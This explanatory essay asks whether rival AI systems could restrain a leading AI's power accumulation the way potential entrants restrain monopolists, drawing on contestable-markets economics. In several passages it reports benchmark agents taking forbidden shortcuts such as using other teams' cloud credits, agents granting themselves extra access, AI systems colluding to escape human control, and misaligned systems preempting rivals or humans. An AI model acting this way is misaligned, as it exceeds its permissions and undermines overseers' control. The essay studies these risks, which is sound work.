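# Whether rival AI systems deter power accumulation in the way potential market entrants do

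## What does it mean for a rival to restrain an AI system?

Potential competition is the pressure that firms outside a market put on a firm inside it. Suppose only one airline flies between two small cities. High fares would give another carrier with a spare aircraft a reason to start flying the route next month, so the airline may keep its fares low even though it has no competitor on the route yet. Economists call the airline the incumbent and the other carrier a potential entrant. The theory of contestable markets describes when the threat of entry alone keeps a sole seller's prices low.

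Some writers on artificial intelligence hope for a similar effect among AI systems. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. Rivals would restrain an agent that had more computing power, money and access than any other if it took less than it could because other agents could oppose it or people could replace it with one of them. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026), in *contemplating artificial intelligence*, wants AI systems diverse enough to hold each other accountable and prevent what he calls monoliths. Whether rivals would have this effect depends a good deal on why an agent would accumulate resources.

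### Why an AI agent would seek resources

The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek resources is instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means help with almost any end. For example, an agent trying to cure a disease and an agent running a shop can both do more with extra computers. Resource seeking means acquiring compute, money, access or influence because they help with the agent's goal, whatever it is.

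Tarsney (2025) formalises the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it could bring about from there. One position carries more power than another if its set contains every lottery in the other's set and at least one more. He assumes that the agent's goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger set. Money, energy and compute tend to enlarge the set, though Tarsney concedes that this claim requires some idealisation.

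The result is limited because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is the exception because no such agent would rank any other position above it. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most when near-absolute power is within reach. It predicts little in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for that much power and trying to get it is risky. So rivals may weaken the motive to seek power by putting near-absolute power out of reach. This does not show that they restrain anyone, since an agent whose behaviour is harder to predict may still seek power.

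Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the leading arguments do not establish the much stronger claim that an agent will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. The question about rivals requires only that the agent will pursue power to some extent. But his point complicates any test of whether rivals restrain an agent, because the agent may leave resources alone out of concern for others rather than because of its rivals, just as an airline may have low fares because its owner is generous.

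In the second essay of his series on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three conditions that must hold before an AI system would seek power in ways its makers did not intend. First, it must make plans that drive its behaviour, carry them through, and consider grabbing power as one of its options. Second, it must care about outcomes over a long enough period for the power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to hack into extra compute, however much that would help. Third, the attempt must look worthwhile overall.

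Carlsmith thinks that people often neglect this last condition. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She puts her chances at one half, and if she succeeds she will have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money under those circumstances (Carlsmith calls this ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion), and how content she is with her job as it stands (satisfaction). He does not assume that agents calculate strict expected values, but a simple inequality gives the shape of the thing. With *p* for the chance of success, the agent makes the attempt if

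*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

A rival affects both sides of the inequality, and the hope that rivals will restrain a leader is based only on the left side, where a rival makes an attempt less likely to succeed. As an invented example, an agent has ambition 10, inhibition 1, failure aversion 4, satisfaction 3, and an even chance of success. The left side comes to 2.5, which is less than 3, so the agent behaves. If a rival cuts the chance of success to 0.4, the left side falls to 1.2 and the attempt looks worse. But if the rival is also likely to take much of what the agent has unless the agent acts, satisfaction might drop from 3 to 1. That is below 1.2, so an agent that was behaving well now has a reason to make the attempt.

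The available evidence suggests that present-day systems do not often seek resources. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading models work as administrators of a Linux computer. They counted any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the job required as power-seeking. For example, one task was to create a user account with read-only access to some logs, and a model that also gave itself password-free control of the machine would have counted. Over 2,800 tasks, they estimated rates between zero and about 5% per model, after correcting for the errors of their automated judges.

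Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models jobs with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. One shortcut was to cover a budget shortfall with another team's cloud credits, without the finance department's approval. Agents took the shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. That fits Carlsmith's framework fairly well, because a blocked procedure makes the honest option worse. A rival that took away an agent's legitimate means of reaching its goal might also make the agent more likely to take shortcuts. However, the agents in both benchmarks worked alone and for small stakes, so the results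 provide a baseline without rivals but little evidence of how an agent would act with great power within reach.

### One leader or several

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a future as unipolar if a single superintelligent system shapes it, and as multipolar if several do, whether by cooperating or fighting. People also use "unipolar" more loosely for a world that one AI system dominates, and "multipolar" for a world with several AI systems of comparable power.

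A leader in a multipolar world may be well ahead and still have to take its rivals into account, until it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Carlsmith quotes, defined this as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the term to states, and adds that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. In the inequality above, such an advantage pushes *p* close to 1, so fear of failure no longer restrains the agent. Inhibitions also matter less, since an agent with many routes to power can probably find one that it does not mind taking. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if progress were very fast. He does not think it obvious, because somewhat weaker systems would already exist, some of them guarding the new one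 inside the same project, and other projects' systems would be gaining power as well.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome. Suppose each new system has a one in ten chance of sharing human values. A single victor would then have only a one in ten chance of sharing them, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side, and people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The danger Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see is lasting war between AI systems, with humans as the civilian casualties. They also expect a powerful system would find it useful to prevent the rise of any other that could stop it, and they model when an attack would come early enough to do so.

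### The comparison, term by term

| Economic term | On the airline route | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | The only airline flying | The system with the most compute, access and influence |
| Potential entrant | A carrier that could start flying | A system not yet trained, released or connected that could replace or oppose the leader |
| Price above cost | Fares higher than the flight costs to provide | Resources held beyond what the system's tasks require |
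| Sunk cost | Spending that a carrier loses if it leaves the route | Training and other spending that a failed challenger cannot recover |
| Speed of response | How quickly the incumbent can cut its fares | How quickly the leader can outbid, shut out or disable a challenger |

The third row already has a working measure, since Azarm and colleagues compare what an agent acquires with what it needed. The row on sunk cost is harder to judge because "entry" could mean building a new system or bringing in another copy of a finished one, and the copy may cost little by comparison. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of copies.

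The second row of the comparison is a problem because most of the AI systems that people have in mind as a check on a leader are already in use, which makes them actual competitors. Two airlines on the same route may compete hard, or each may keep its fares high because it expects the other to do the same. An airline that stays off the route can do neither. Hammond and colleagues list collusion among the main ways in which groups of AI agents could go wrong, and Carlsmith warns that people who rely on some powerful agents to check another are at risk if the agents team up, or if each pursues its own ends. A potential entrant in the strict sense would be something like a finished model that its developer has not released. Evidence about agents that already interact applies only indirectly to potential entrants.

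In economic theory, potential entrants restrain prices, whereas the worry about AI is that a system will accumulate resources. An airline that raises its fares in spring can cut them in summer when a competitor arrives. Compute, money and access build up over time, and an agent that has gathered plenty of them is harder to challenge afterwards. Tarsney notes that power need not be rivalrous. For example, if a group of friends ordering pizza would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. But once agents want different things and will not defer, one of them can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. The most serious difficulty for the analogy seems to be that accumulating resources may be the best defence against a challenger, whereas charging high prices attracts one.

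Market entrants also have legal protection against force. A carrier thinking of entering the route worries about a fare war, but does not expect the incumbent to sabotage its aircraft. A reply to Brin on the forum LessWrong, *friendlier ai through politics*, objects that AI systems can argue politely and hold one another to account only if something already constrains them from using force on each other, so rivalry presupposes part of the safety it was meant to supply. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, argue that under existing law humans and advanced AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would be damaging. They propose legal rights for AI systems to reduce the danger. Their model has humans on one side, so applying it to two AI agents is a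 further step, but agents that no court protects from each other do not seem better placed.

### Companies and their agents

These difficulties are less severe for the companies that develop AI. Developers charge prices, sign contracts and answer to courts, so the economics of entry applies to them more or less directly, but to the agents themselves only by analogy. One kind of competition can also exist without the other. In an earlier post, *can dumb apes plan for future ai*, Brin (2023) argues that rivalry among AI systems is impossible if one corporation or politburo controls them all, and that they have to be separate individuals first.

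Carlsmith suggests counting each running copy of a model as a separate AI, then asking how easily the copies could coordinate, whether they would want to, and how closely their faults are correlated. Copies of one model probably share their goals, though they might not if each wanted power for itself. Suppose an agent built by company A needs help from company B's agent to break free of human control. B's agent is more likely to refuse if B trained it by quite different methods. If both companies adapted the same underlying model, their agents may provide very little check on each other, even if the companies compete fiercely for customers. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.

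### Restraint, build-up and preemption

A leading company or agent that sees a rival might take less power than it could, so as not to provoke opposition or give anyone a reason to replace it. This restraint is comparable to an incumbent keeping its fares low to deter entrants.

A leading AI system might respond to a rival by building up instead of holding back, acquiring more power sooner until a challenge looks hopeless. An airline does something similar when it leases every free gate at an airport to keep competitors out. An observer who measures only how much the leader holds would see no sign of restraint, even though the rival caused the build-up.

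Preemption goes further because the leader buys, excludes or disables the rival before it is strong enough to compete. Among agents, the target need not be the rival. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a case with two misaligned systems, one of which moves against humans first to get ahead of the other. The paper's proofs cover only one AI system facing one human. Its conjecture for larger groups is that some conflict is unavoidable if even one agent expects to do at least as well by seizing power as by not seizing it. If that is right, adding rivals also adds agents that might move first.

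## When does the threat of entry alone discipline a monopolist?

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory of contestable markets in a 1982 book. They argued that under certain conditions a monopolist would earn no more than an ordinary return. Economists had tended to see monopoly as the worst arrangement, with results improving steadily as more firms joined the market. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982), Baumol's presidential address to the American Economic Association, summarizes the argument.

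A market is perfectly contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. Entry can be expensive and still count as free, as long as a newcomer can use the same methods as the incumbent at the same cost and customers think its product is just as good. Exit costs nothing if a firm that leaves can recover everything it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear and tear. Baumol also assumes that potential entrants decide whether to enter by looking at the incumbent's present prices, not the prices it might charge after they enter. Much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

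### Hit-and-run entry

Suppose only one airline flies between two small cities, and its fares are well above its costs, even counting a normal return on the owners' money as a cost. Another carrier could lease the same kind of aircraft, charge slightly less, win all the passengers and earn almost as much as the incumbent did. If the incumbent then cut its fares, the newcomer could return the aircraft, keep what it had earned, and be no worse off than if it had never entered.

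Economists call this hit-and-run entry. Since leaving costs nothing, entry is worthwhile even for a few days of profit, so any excess profit will attract a rival. The incumbent can stay alone on the route only if its fares just cover its costs. Waste attracts entrants too. An airline that used two crews when it needed only one would have to charge passengers for both, and a carrier using one crew could undercut it.

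Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the number of passengers a month be 100 minus the fare, let each passenger cost the airline 20, and let the lease on the aircraft cost 1,200 a month, with the right to return it on any day. At a fare of *p* the monthly profit is

(*p* − 20) × (100 − *p*) − 1,200.

An airline that faced no threat of entry would charge 60. It would carry 40 passengers, make 40 on each, and have 400 left after paying for the aircraft. But a newcomer could charge 59 and earn 399. A newcomer could also profitably undercut a fare of 50, where the profit is still 300. The lowest fare that covers the airline's costs is 40, at which 60 passengers each pay 20 more than they cost to carry. In a perfectly contestable market, the threat of entry alone lowers the fare from 60 to 40.

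Baumol thought that real markets were like this only approximately, and only in some industries. He offered perfect contestability as a benchmark, much as economists use perfect competition. He also drew the practical lesson that where entry costs are negligible, a long history without entrants may be a sign that the incumbent has behaved well.

He also found a case in which the threat is too strong. Suppose demand is growing and large plants cost less per unit of capacity than small ones. The incumbent builds a plant for today's demand and extends it decades later, because building everything at the start would leave too much capacity idle for too long. The extension is small, so it costs more per unit of capacity. If the incumbent's prices are low enough to keep out a firm that copies its first plant, it has to charge a high price later to pay for the extension, and that price attracts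 a newcomer that builds one large plant from scratch. No set of prices keeps out both entrants, so the incumbent may lose its market even though no other firm could have supplied customers more cheaply over the whole period.

### Sunk costs and the speed of the response

Suppose now that the newcomer also has to spend 100 on advertising, which it cannot get back when it leaves. If the incumbent charges 60, the newcomer earns close to 400 a month until the incumbent responds. With a response time of *T* months, coming in pays only if

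400 × *T* > 100.

An incumbent that can cut its fares within a quarter of a month, or about a week, of a newcomer's entry can therefore keep charging the full monopoly fare. A slower incumbent has to charge less in advance to keep newcomers away, which economists call limit pricing. The highest safe fare is the one at which the incumbent's monthly profit equals the newcomer's sunk cost divided by the response time in months.

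| Incumbent's response time | Highest fare that keeps entrants out | Incumbent's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a month or less | 60 | 400 |
| Half a month | 45.9 | 200 |
| One month | 42.7 | 100 |
| Two months | 41.3 | 50 |

The incumbent presumably had to pay for its own advertising at some point, so not all of the profit in the last column is excess.

*The Nature and Scope of Contestability Theory* (Schwartz, 1986) challenges the theory by showing that, even when exit is easy, hit-and-run entry does not pay if incumbents change their prices quickly enough. Schwartz thought that only data from real markets could show how quickly they do so, and that the available evidence suggested they respond fast enough to defeat the threat of entry.

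Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, considers the extreme case in which the incumbent responds to entry immediately. Two firms can make the same product at the same constant unit cost, but the second must pay a small sunk cost to enter. If it enters, the firms undercut each other until the price reaches unit cost, so the entrant cannot recover the sunk cost. It foresees this and stays out, and the incumbent charges the monopoly price as if there were no potential entrant. This holds for any sunk cost above zero. A potential entrant bases its decision on the profits it expects after entry rather than on the incumbent's current profits, so the harder it expects the incumbent to fight, the weaker the threat of entry becomes.

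Having more potential entrants may not help, since each has to worry about the next. In an example from Stiglitz, the incumbent cannot change its price for some time. With two potential entrants, neither enters early, because the other would immediately follow and undercut it. They wait until the incumbent is almost free to respond, when a second newcomer would have too little time left to profit. With three, one enters at once, knowing that the other two will hold each other back. The price stays at the monopoly level in both cases. The exact pattern depends on the details of his model, but the problem seems general, because a firm that can easily take a market can also easily lose it to the next firm.

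Defenders of the theory replied that a market could be nearly contestable, with results close to the ideal. *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development* (Baumol and Lee 1991) describes the disagreement. Schwartz and Reynolds had argued in 1983 that even slight imperfections were likely to cause large departures from the ideal, but a series of studies by Kessides suggested that small imperfections have small effects. The airline example shows how both could be right, because the importance of a sunk cost depends on how long the newcomer has to earn it back. If the newcomer sinks only 10 and the incumbent takes half a month to respond, the highest fare the incumbent can charge without attracting entry is 40.5, barely above the contestable fare. If the incumbent responds within an hour, the newcomer can earn only about 0.6 before fares fall, and the same sunk cost protects a fare of 60.

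According to Baumol and Lee, everyone in the dispute came to accept that only evidence could settle it. Stiglitz assumes that entrants are perfectly rational and certain that the incumbent is too. He concedes that if real entrants see even a small chance that the incumbent will not fight, some may take the risk, and a market with small sunk costs might then look much like one with none.

Shepherd objects more broadly in *Concepts of Competition and Efficient Policy in the Telecommunications Sector* that potential entry is secondary to the firms already in a market. He reckons that a potential entrant with an even chance of winning 8% of the market counts for about as much as an existing firm that has 4% and is trying to double it. This seems to assume what he needs to show, because in Baumol's theory an entrant matters for the customers it could take if the incumbent misbehaved, which could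 be all of them. Shepherd is more convincing on retaliation. He expects a dominant firm to cut its prices, perhaps only for a while, or merely threaten to, and he thinks this would often be enough to deter entry.

Shepherd's *Contestability vs. Competition* (1995) adds that two of the theory's key assumptions conflict. An incumbent might well ignore a newcomer with one small aircraft, but no incumbent would ignore one large enough to take every passenger.

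### Contracts signed before entry

An entrant that expects the incumbent to respond too quickly can try to sign up customers before spending anything. Stefanadis (1999), in *Sunk Costs, Contestability, and the Latent Contract Market*, credits this argument to Baumol, Panzar and Willig, among others. For example, an airline that does not yet have an aircraft could offer a route's passengers a fixed fare for several years. If enough of them sign, the airline enters the route, and the incumbent cannot win them back by cutting fares later. If the contracts last as long as the sunk investment, the entrant is sure to recover its money, and the incumbent has to offer equally good terms to keep its customers. The incumbent's price then falls to average cost, including the cost of drawing up the contracts.

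With shorter contracts, the market is only "almost contestable", as Baumol and his colleagues put it in 1983. In the airline example, the length of the contract replaces the response time. A newcomer that has to sink 100 and can bind its passengers for one month is as much of a threat as one facing an incumbent that takes a month to respond, so the highest safe fare is again 42.7. If the advertising also lasts a month, a profit of 100 only covers the cost of renewing it, and the incumbent earns no excess profit.

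Schwartz and Reynolds doubted that firms outside a market could offer such contracts in many industries, and Schwartz later argued that this kind of threat was unlikely to check monopoly prices either. Customers also face a coordination problem. In Stefanadis's model, an entrant's contracts are valid only if it enters, and it enters only if enough customers sign. He assumes that customers decide one after another. If they all decided at once, each might refuse because it expected the others to.

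Stiglitz goes further and argues that contracts can protect a monopoly. In his example, a new group of customers appears each year and signs lifetime contracts, because signing once is cheaper than signing every year. Older customers cannot switch, so a new firm can compete only for the latest group. One firm enters for each group and charges the most its members will pay. The market may have dozens of firms, all charging the monopoly price.

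Stefanadis replies that customers may not need to sign a contract. If the monopolist and its customers deal with each other indefinitely, and ordinary sales are cheaper to arrange than long contracts, the monopolist may keep its prices low to keep customers from turning to an entrant. His example is American railways, where many freight customers can reach only one line. Houston Lighting & Power, an electricity company, spent $24 million on ten miles of track to connect to a rival railway. After customers had built more than a dozen such connections, railways began to offer better rates and service to discourage more. Small customers could not afford to build track and had less success. So the threat of turning to an entrant may restrain a monopolist only in its dealings with customers who could plausibly do so.

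### From airlines to AI systems

An AI company that runs its service on rented servers can stop paying for them when it leaves the market, much as an airline can with leased aircraft. But Stiglitz points out that most research spending is sunk, since a scientist's time can't be recovered once it is used, and the same is true of the computer time used to train a model. A company that already has a general-purpose model, though, might offer it to law firms one month and to hospitals the next, losing little if the law firms don't pay for it. The threat of entry could therefore be fairly strong in the market for a particular AI service and weak in the market for the most capable models.

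Uncertainty adds to the sunk cost of training. The economist Pindyck argues that a firm that invests gives up the option to wait for better information about its returns, and that this lost option is a sunk cost just as the price of a machine is. A company that trains a model today gives up the chance to learn which methods work, or what customers will pay, before it commits its money.

A small amount of early research can also protect a leader. Stiglitz, developing an idea from earlier work with Partha Dasgupta, imagines two firms racing for a patent that requires a fixed number of experiments. The leader does a few of them early and makes it known that it will match whatever the other firm does. The other firm can never get ahead, so it does not start, and the leader returns to the unhurried pace of a monopolist. This works only if the leader can see what its rival is doing and respond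 quickly. Otherwise, the rival may leap ahead. By this reasoning, an AI company that trains its models in secret would be harder to deter than one whose progress everyone can follow.

A company that sells access to a model can lower its price by editing a list, and an AI agent that manages prices could do it within minutes of a rival's announcement. Some firms already promise in their contracts to match any lower offer. Stiglitz notes that this looks like competition, but entrants learn from it that they will win no customers. A firm could use software to extend the same promise to everyone at no cost. Differences between AI models weaken this defence. Stiglitz finds that price wars are milder when products differ, so an entrant can expect to earn something even after the incumbent has responded. Prices then stay above cost, but more firms enter.

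Long contracts could help an AI entrant only if customers were willing to sign for a product that does not exist yet. Stiglitz doubts that such contracts are possible in some research markets, because nobody can specify in advance what the new product will be, when it will arrive or how much it should cost. Much the same problem applies to a model that its developer has yet to train, but not to one that is finished and unreleased, so the existing system is again the more credible entrant.

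The assumption of equal technology drew early criticism. Amavilah (2012) writes in *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure* that the economists Michael Spence and William Brock both asked why every firm should have the same methods available. On the airline route, suppose a newcomer's cost per passenger is 30 instead of 20. At a fare of 60 it would carry 40 passengers, make 30 on each, and have nothing left after paying 1,200 for the aircraft. The incumbent can then safely charge the full monopoly fare, even if the newcomer could leave without loss and the incumbent never responded.

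An AI company might have a similar advantage if its model did the same work with less compute, or if it had learned from serving more customers. Shepherd describes how the firm furthest along such a learning curve can stay ahead without being better in any other way, especially while the technology is still improving. An entrant can reduce this disadvantage by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it competes on equal terms only if that model is about as good as the leader's.

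Among AI agents, the argument works best where people decide how many resources an agent gets. Suppose a company's purchasing agent uses ten times as much compute as the job requires. Such waste cannot last in a contestable market, because the company could replace the agent with one that does the same work for less. If replacement is quick and cheap, the possibility alone might limit the agent's resource use, provided that the agent or its developer takes it into account.

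Hit-and-run entry works because the newcomer keeps what it has earned when it leaves, as an airline keeps the fares from a route it served briefly. If a leading AI agent holds compute or money that nobody can withdraw, a rival that took over some of that compute for a week would gain little, because it would have to keep defending the compute or give it up. The leader might also respond by outbidding the rival for compute or cutting off its access, rather than by lowering prices as an airline would.

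For AI companies, equal technology probably matters most, because a challenger with a clearly worse model gains nothing from easy exit or an incumbent that is slow to respond. When the models are comparable, the speed of the incumbent's response seems to matter more than the size of the sunk cost. Rented compute and finished models can make sunk costs small, but probably not small enough to make entry profitable against an incumbent that responds within the hour. For agents that no one has the power to replace, the most important assumption is that an entrant can leave safely with its gains, which Baumol had no reason to discuss.

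## Does a threatened incumbent hold back, build up or buy out its rivals?

In Baumol's theory, an incumbent can protect itself from potential entrants only by charging less. Real incumbents can also build more capacity than they need, tie customers to long contracts, or buy the technology a newcomer would have used. Some of these responses leave the incumbent with more assets than it would have had without a potential rival, which is the outcome people worry about with AI systems.

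### Low prices as a signal

Economists have suspected since at least the 1930s that monopolists keep prices low to keep other firms out. Joe Bain and Paolo Sylos Labini each published a book on the subject in 1956. It was hard to explain why a low price today should deter a firm that will be selling tomorrow. Gedge, Roberts and Sweeting (2014) point out in *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing* that early writers often assumed that newcomers expect the incumbent to keep its old price.

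Franco Modigliani, who reviewed Sylos Labini's book in 1958, made the slightly different assumption that newcomers expect the incumbent to keep selling the same amount, so the price falls when they add their own output. Economists call this the Sylos postulate, perhaps unfairly. According to Rancan's *The Origin of the Sylos Postulate* (2015), Sylos Labini cared mainly about how industrial concentration affects economic development, and Modigliani shifted attention to what firms expect of each other.

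Roberts and Milgrom (1982) argue in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* that a rational newcomer that knows everything relevant ignores the price before entry, so the incumbent has no reason to lower it. Stiglitz later made the same objection to Baumol's theory. But Roberts and Milgrom also show that low prices can make sense if the incumbent knows something the newcomer doesn't, such as its own costs.

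Suppose the number of units sold each year is 100 minus the price, and the incumbent's cost per unit is either 20 or 40. A newcomer would lose money if the incumbent's cost is 20 and make money if it is 40, but it doesn't know the incumbent's cost. With no threat of entry, the efficient incumbent would charge 60 and earn 1,600 a year, and the inefficient one would charge 70 and earn 900. Say that entry after the first year would cut these profits to 900 and 275 respectively.

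An efficient incumbent wants the newcomer to know that it is efficient. Charging 60 does not prove this, because an inefficient firm might charge 60 as a bluff. The bluff would cost it only 100 in the first year and, if it worked, would save it 625 in the second. At a price of 45, the inefficient firm no longer gains by bluffing. It would earn 275 in the first year and 900 in the second, the same total it would get by charging 70 and letting the newcomer in. So a newcomer that sees a price of 45 or slightly less can conclude that the incumbent is efficient. The efficient firm gives up 225 in the first year to protect 700 in the second.

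Customers pay 45 instead of 60 because of the threat of entry, but the newcomer now knows the incumbent's costs and enters in exactly the cases in which it would have entered if it had known them all along. Sometimes, though, both kinds of incumbent charge the same price and the newcomer learns nothing from it. It may then stay away when it would have beaten an inefficient incumbent, or enter by mistake against an efficient one. Roberts and Milgrom found that, overall, entry can be less likely, equally likely or more likely than if the newcomer had known the incumbent's costs.

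An incumbent may have to show more than once that its costs are low. In Gedge and colleagues' model, built to explain airline fares, the incumbent's costs drift over time, so last year's low price soon becomes weak evidence of its current costs. The incumbent therefore has to keep its prices low until a rival enters.

An AI agent that does its job with little compute gives its owner similar evidence that a replacement would do no better. This could be a reason for an agent to hold back, provided that a wasteful agent could not easily imitate it, for instance by doing the work less carefully. The owner would also have to see everything the agent uses, because low compute use on the job is no evidence about compute or money that the agent has collected elsewhere.

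### Lower prices from a larger incumbent

The Sylos postulate leads to a different kind of deterrence. In an example with the same demand, everyone knows that each unit costs 20 to make, and entry costs 225. The monopolist sells 40 units at a price of 60. If a newcomer expects the monopolist to keep selling 40, the newcomer does best by selling 20. The price then falls to 40, and the newcomer makes 20 on each unit, or 400 in total, which more than covers the cost of entry.

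If the incumbent sells *q* units, the newcomer's best output is (80 − *q*)/2, and its profit before the cost of entry is the square of that number. Entry stops being worthwhile when

((80 − *q*)/2)² = 225,

which gives *q* = 50. An incumbent that binds itself to sell 50 units gets a price of 50, keeps the newcomer out and earns 1,500. If it lets the newcomer in, it can earn at most 800. So it gives up 100 of its monopoly profit to avoid losing 800.

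The threat of entry lowers this incumbent's price from 60 to 50, but it also leads the incumbent to produce a quarter more, which requires a quarter more capacity. An AI company that behaved this way would charge less for its models and control more computers. Low prices are therefore poor evidence that potential entrants are limiting how much a leader accumulates.

### Would the incumbent carry out the threat?

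The example assumes that the incumbent will really sell 50 units if the newcomer arrives. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (a working paper published in a journal the next year), Dixit (1979) asked how an incumbent's decisions before entry affect what a newcomer expects afterwards. In his model, the incumbent first chooses its capacity, then the newcomer decides whether to enter, and finally the firms choose how much to sell. The incumbent can add capacity later but cannot get rid of what it has built.

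Suppose the whole cost of 20 per unit is spent on building capacity, and using the capacity costs nothing. The incumbent builds capacity for 50 units, and a newcomer enters anyway and makes 15. If the incumbent sells all 50 units, the price is 35 and its revenue is 1,750. It would rather cut back to 42.5 units, because the price would then also be 42.5 and its revenue about 1,806.

The newcomer foresees this and plans to make more than 15. The incumbent ends up making 40 units and the newcomer 20, and neither would gain by changing its output. The newcomer makes a profit of 175 after paying to enter. The incumbent takes in 1,600 but has spent 1,000 on capacity, which leaves it with 600. It could have had 800 if it had built capacity for only 40 units.

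According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, capacity is a believable threat only up to the amount the incumbent would want to use after entry. In the notes' example, this limit is 40, which a monopolist would have built anyway, so the incumbent needs some other way to commit itself.

Capacity deters entry better when it is expensive. Suppose it costs 40 per unit instead of 20, and entry costs 100. A monopolist with no rivals in sight would build for 30 units and charge 70. If it builds for 40, a newcomer's best plan is to sell 10 units, which would only just cover the cost of entry, so it stays out. The incumbent's threat to use all its capacity is believable because it has already paid for that capacity and would still want to use it all if the newcomer arrived. The price falls from 70 to 60, capacity rises by a third, and the incumbent earns 800, compared with at most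 450 if it had let the newcomer in.

This gives an AI company a reason to own its data centres. Rented servers make entry easier, as the airline comparison suggested, but they also make an incumbent's threats less credible, because rivals know it can return the servers as soon as a fight becomes unprofitable.

In Dixit's model, the incumbent always uses all the capacity it builds. Michael Spence had argued in 1977 that firms keep idle capacity to scare off newcomers, but his result relied on threats that the incumbent would not carry out. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) partly supported Spence's idea in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, which found that an incumbent may hold idle capacity when firms compete on price and need time to build. AI companies also need time to build, so a leader might keep more chips than it can use, and an outsider could easily mistake the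 spare chips for poor planning.

An incumbent can also make its threats believable by carrying them out. In the example with 50 units, carrying out the threat against a newcomer making 15 would cost the incumbent only about 56, but even that is too much when there is just one newcomer and one market. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that an incumbent facing several potential entrants may benefit from fighting the early ones at a loss, because the others take note. An AI agent that runs as thousands of copies could build or lose a reputation quickly if everyone expects the copies to behave alike.

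### Could an AI agent bind itself?

An AI agent could make a firmer commitment than a board of directors, but only if nobody can change its program in time and the newcomer knows this. A company could program its agent to sell 50 units whatever happens, and the agent would forgo the extra 56. The company would still be tempted by the extra 56, though, and it can change the program. An agent that could rewrite its own instructions would be in the same position as the company.

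Publishing the agent's code gives a newcomer only limited assurance about how the agent would respond to entry. The newcomer would still have to check that the published version is the one in use. If the agent runs on a neural network, the newcomer could not predict its response by reading the code and would have to rely on tests, which cover only some situations.

Reacting quickly does not solve the problem either. An agent that responds within a minute of entry will still do whatever suits its owner at that point, which in the example means selling 42.5 units. That was enough for Stiglitz's incumbent, which only had to compete normally once a rival appeared, but it is not enough for one that has to sell more than it would like.

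Newcomers can use software to commit too. If a newcomer's agent will sell 50 units whatever the incumbent does, the incumbent has little choice but to give way. If both sides bound themselves to sell 50, the price would be zero. Easy commitments might therefore help whichever side commits first, but cause expensive fights when both sides commit.

Installed chips are probably still the more convincing commitment, since rivals can find out that a data centre exists and its owner cannot easily recover the money. But they are less convincing than a factory that makes only one product, because the owner can rent the chips out or use them for other work.

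### Buying the technology before a rival does

An incumbent can sometimes keep a newcomer from ever having anything to sell. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) describes a model he and David Newbery published in 1982, in which a monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent on a new technology and whoever spends more gets it.

Suppose the incumbent earns 100 as long as it is alone, and each firm earns 30 if the newcomer gets the patent. The newcomer will pay up to 30 for the patent. The incumbent would lose 70 without it, so it will pay up to 70 and can win with a bid of 31. It does not need to be better at research or have any use for the technology. It will bid more than the newcomer because competition would reduce the total profit from 100 to 60.

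If the products were different enough for each firm to earn 60, the incumbent would lose only 40 and the newcomer would gain 60, so the newcomer would win. The result also requires the patent to be the only way into the market. If a newcomer could enter with any one of three technologies, each worth 30 to it, keeping it out would cost the incumbent at least 90, which is more than defending the monopoly is worth. Gilbert lists other conditions, including that the higher spender is almost certain to win and that the incumbent faces no competition in the old technology.

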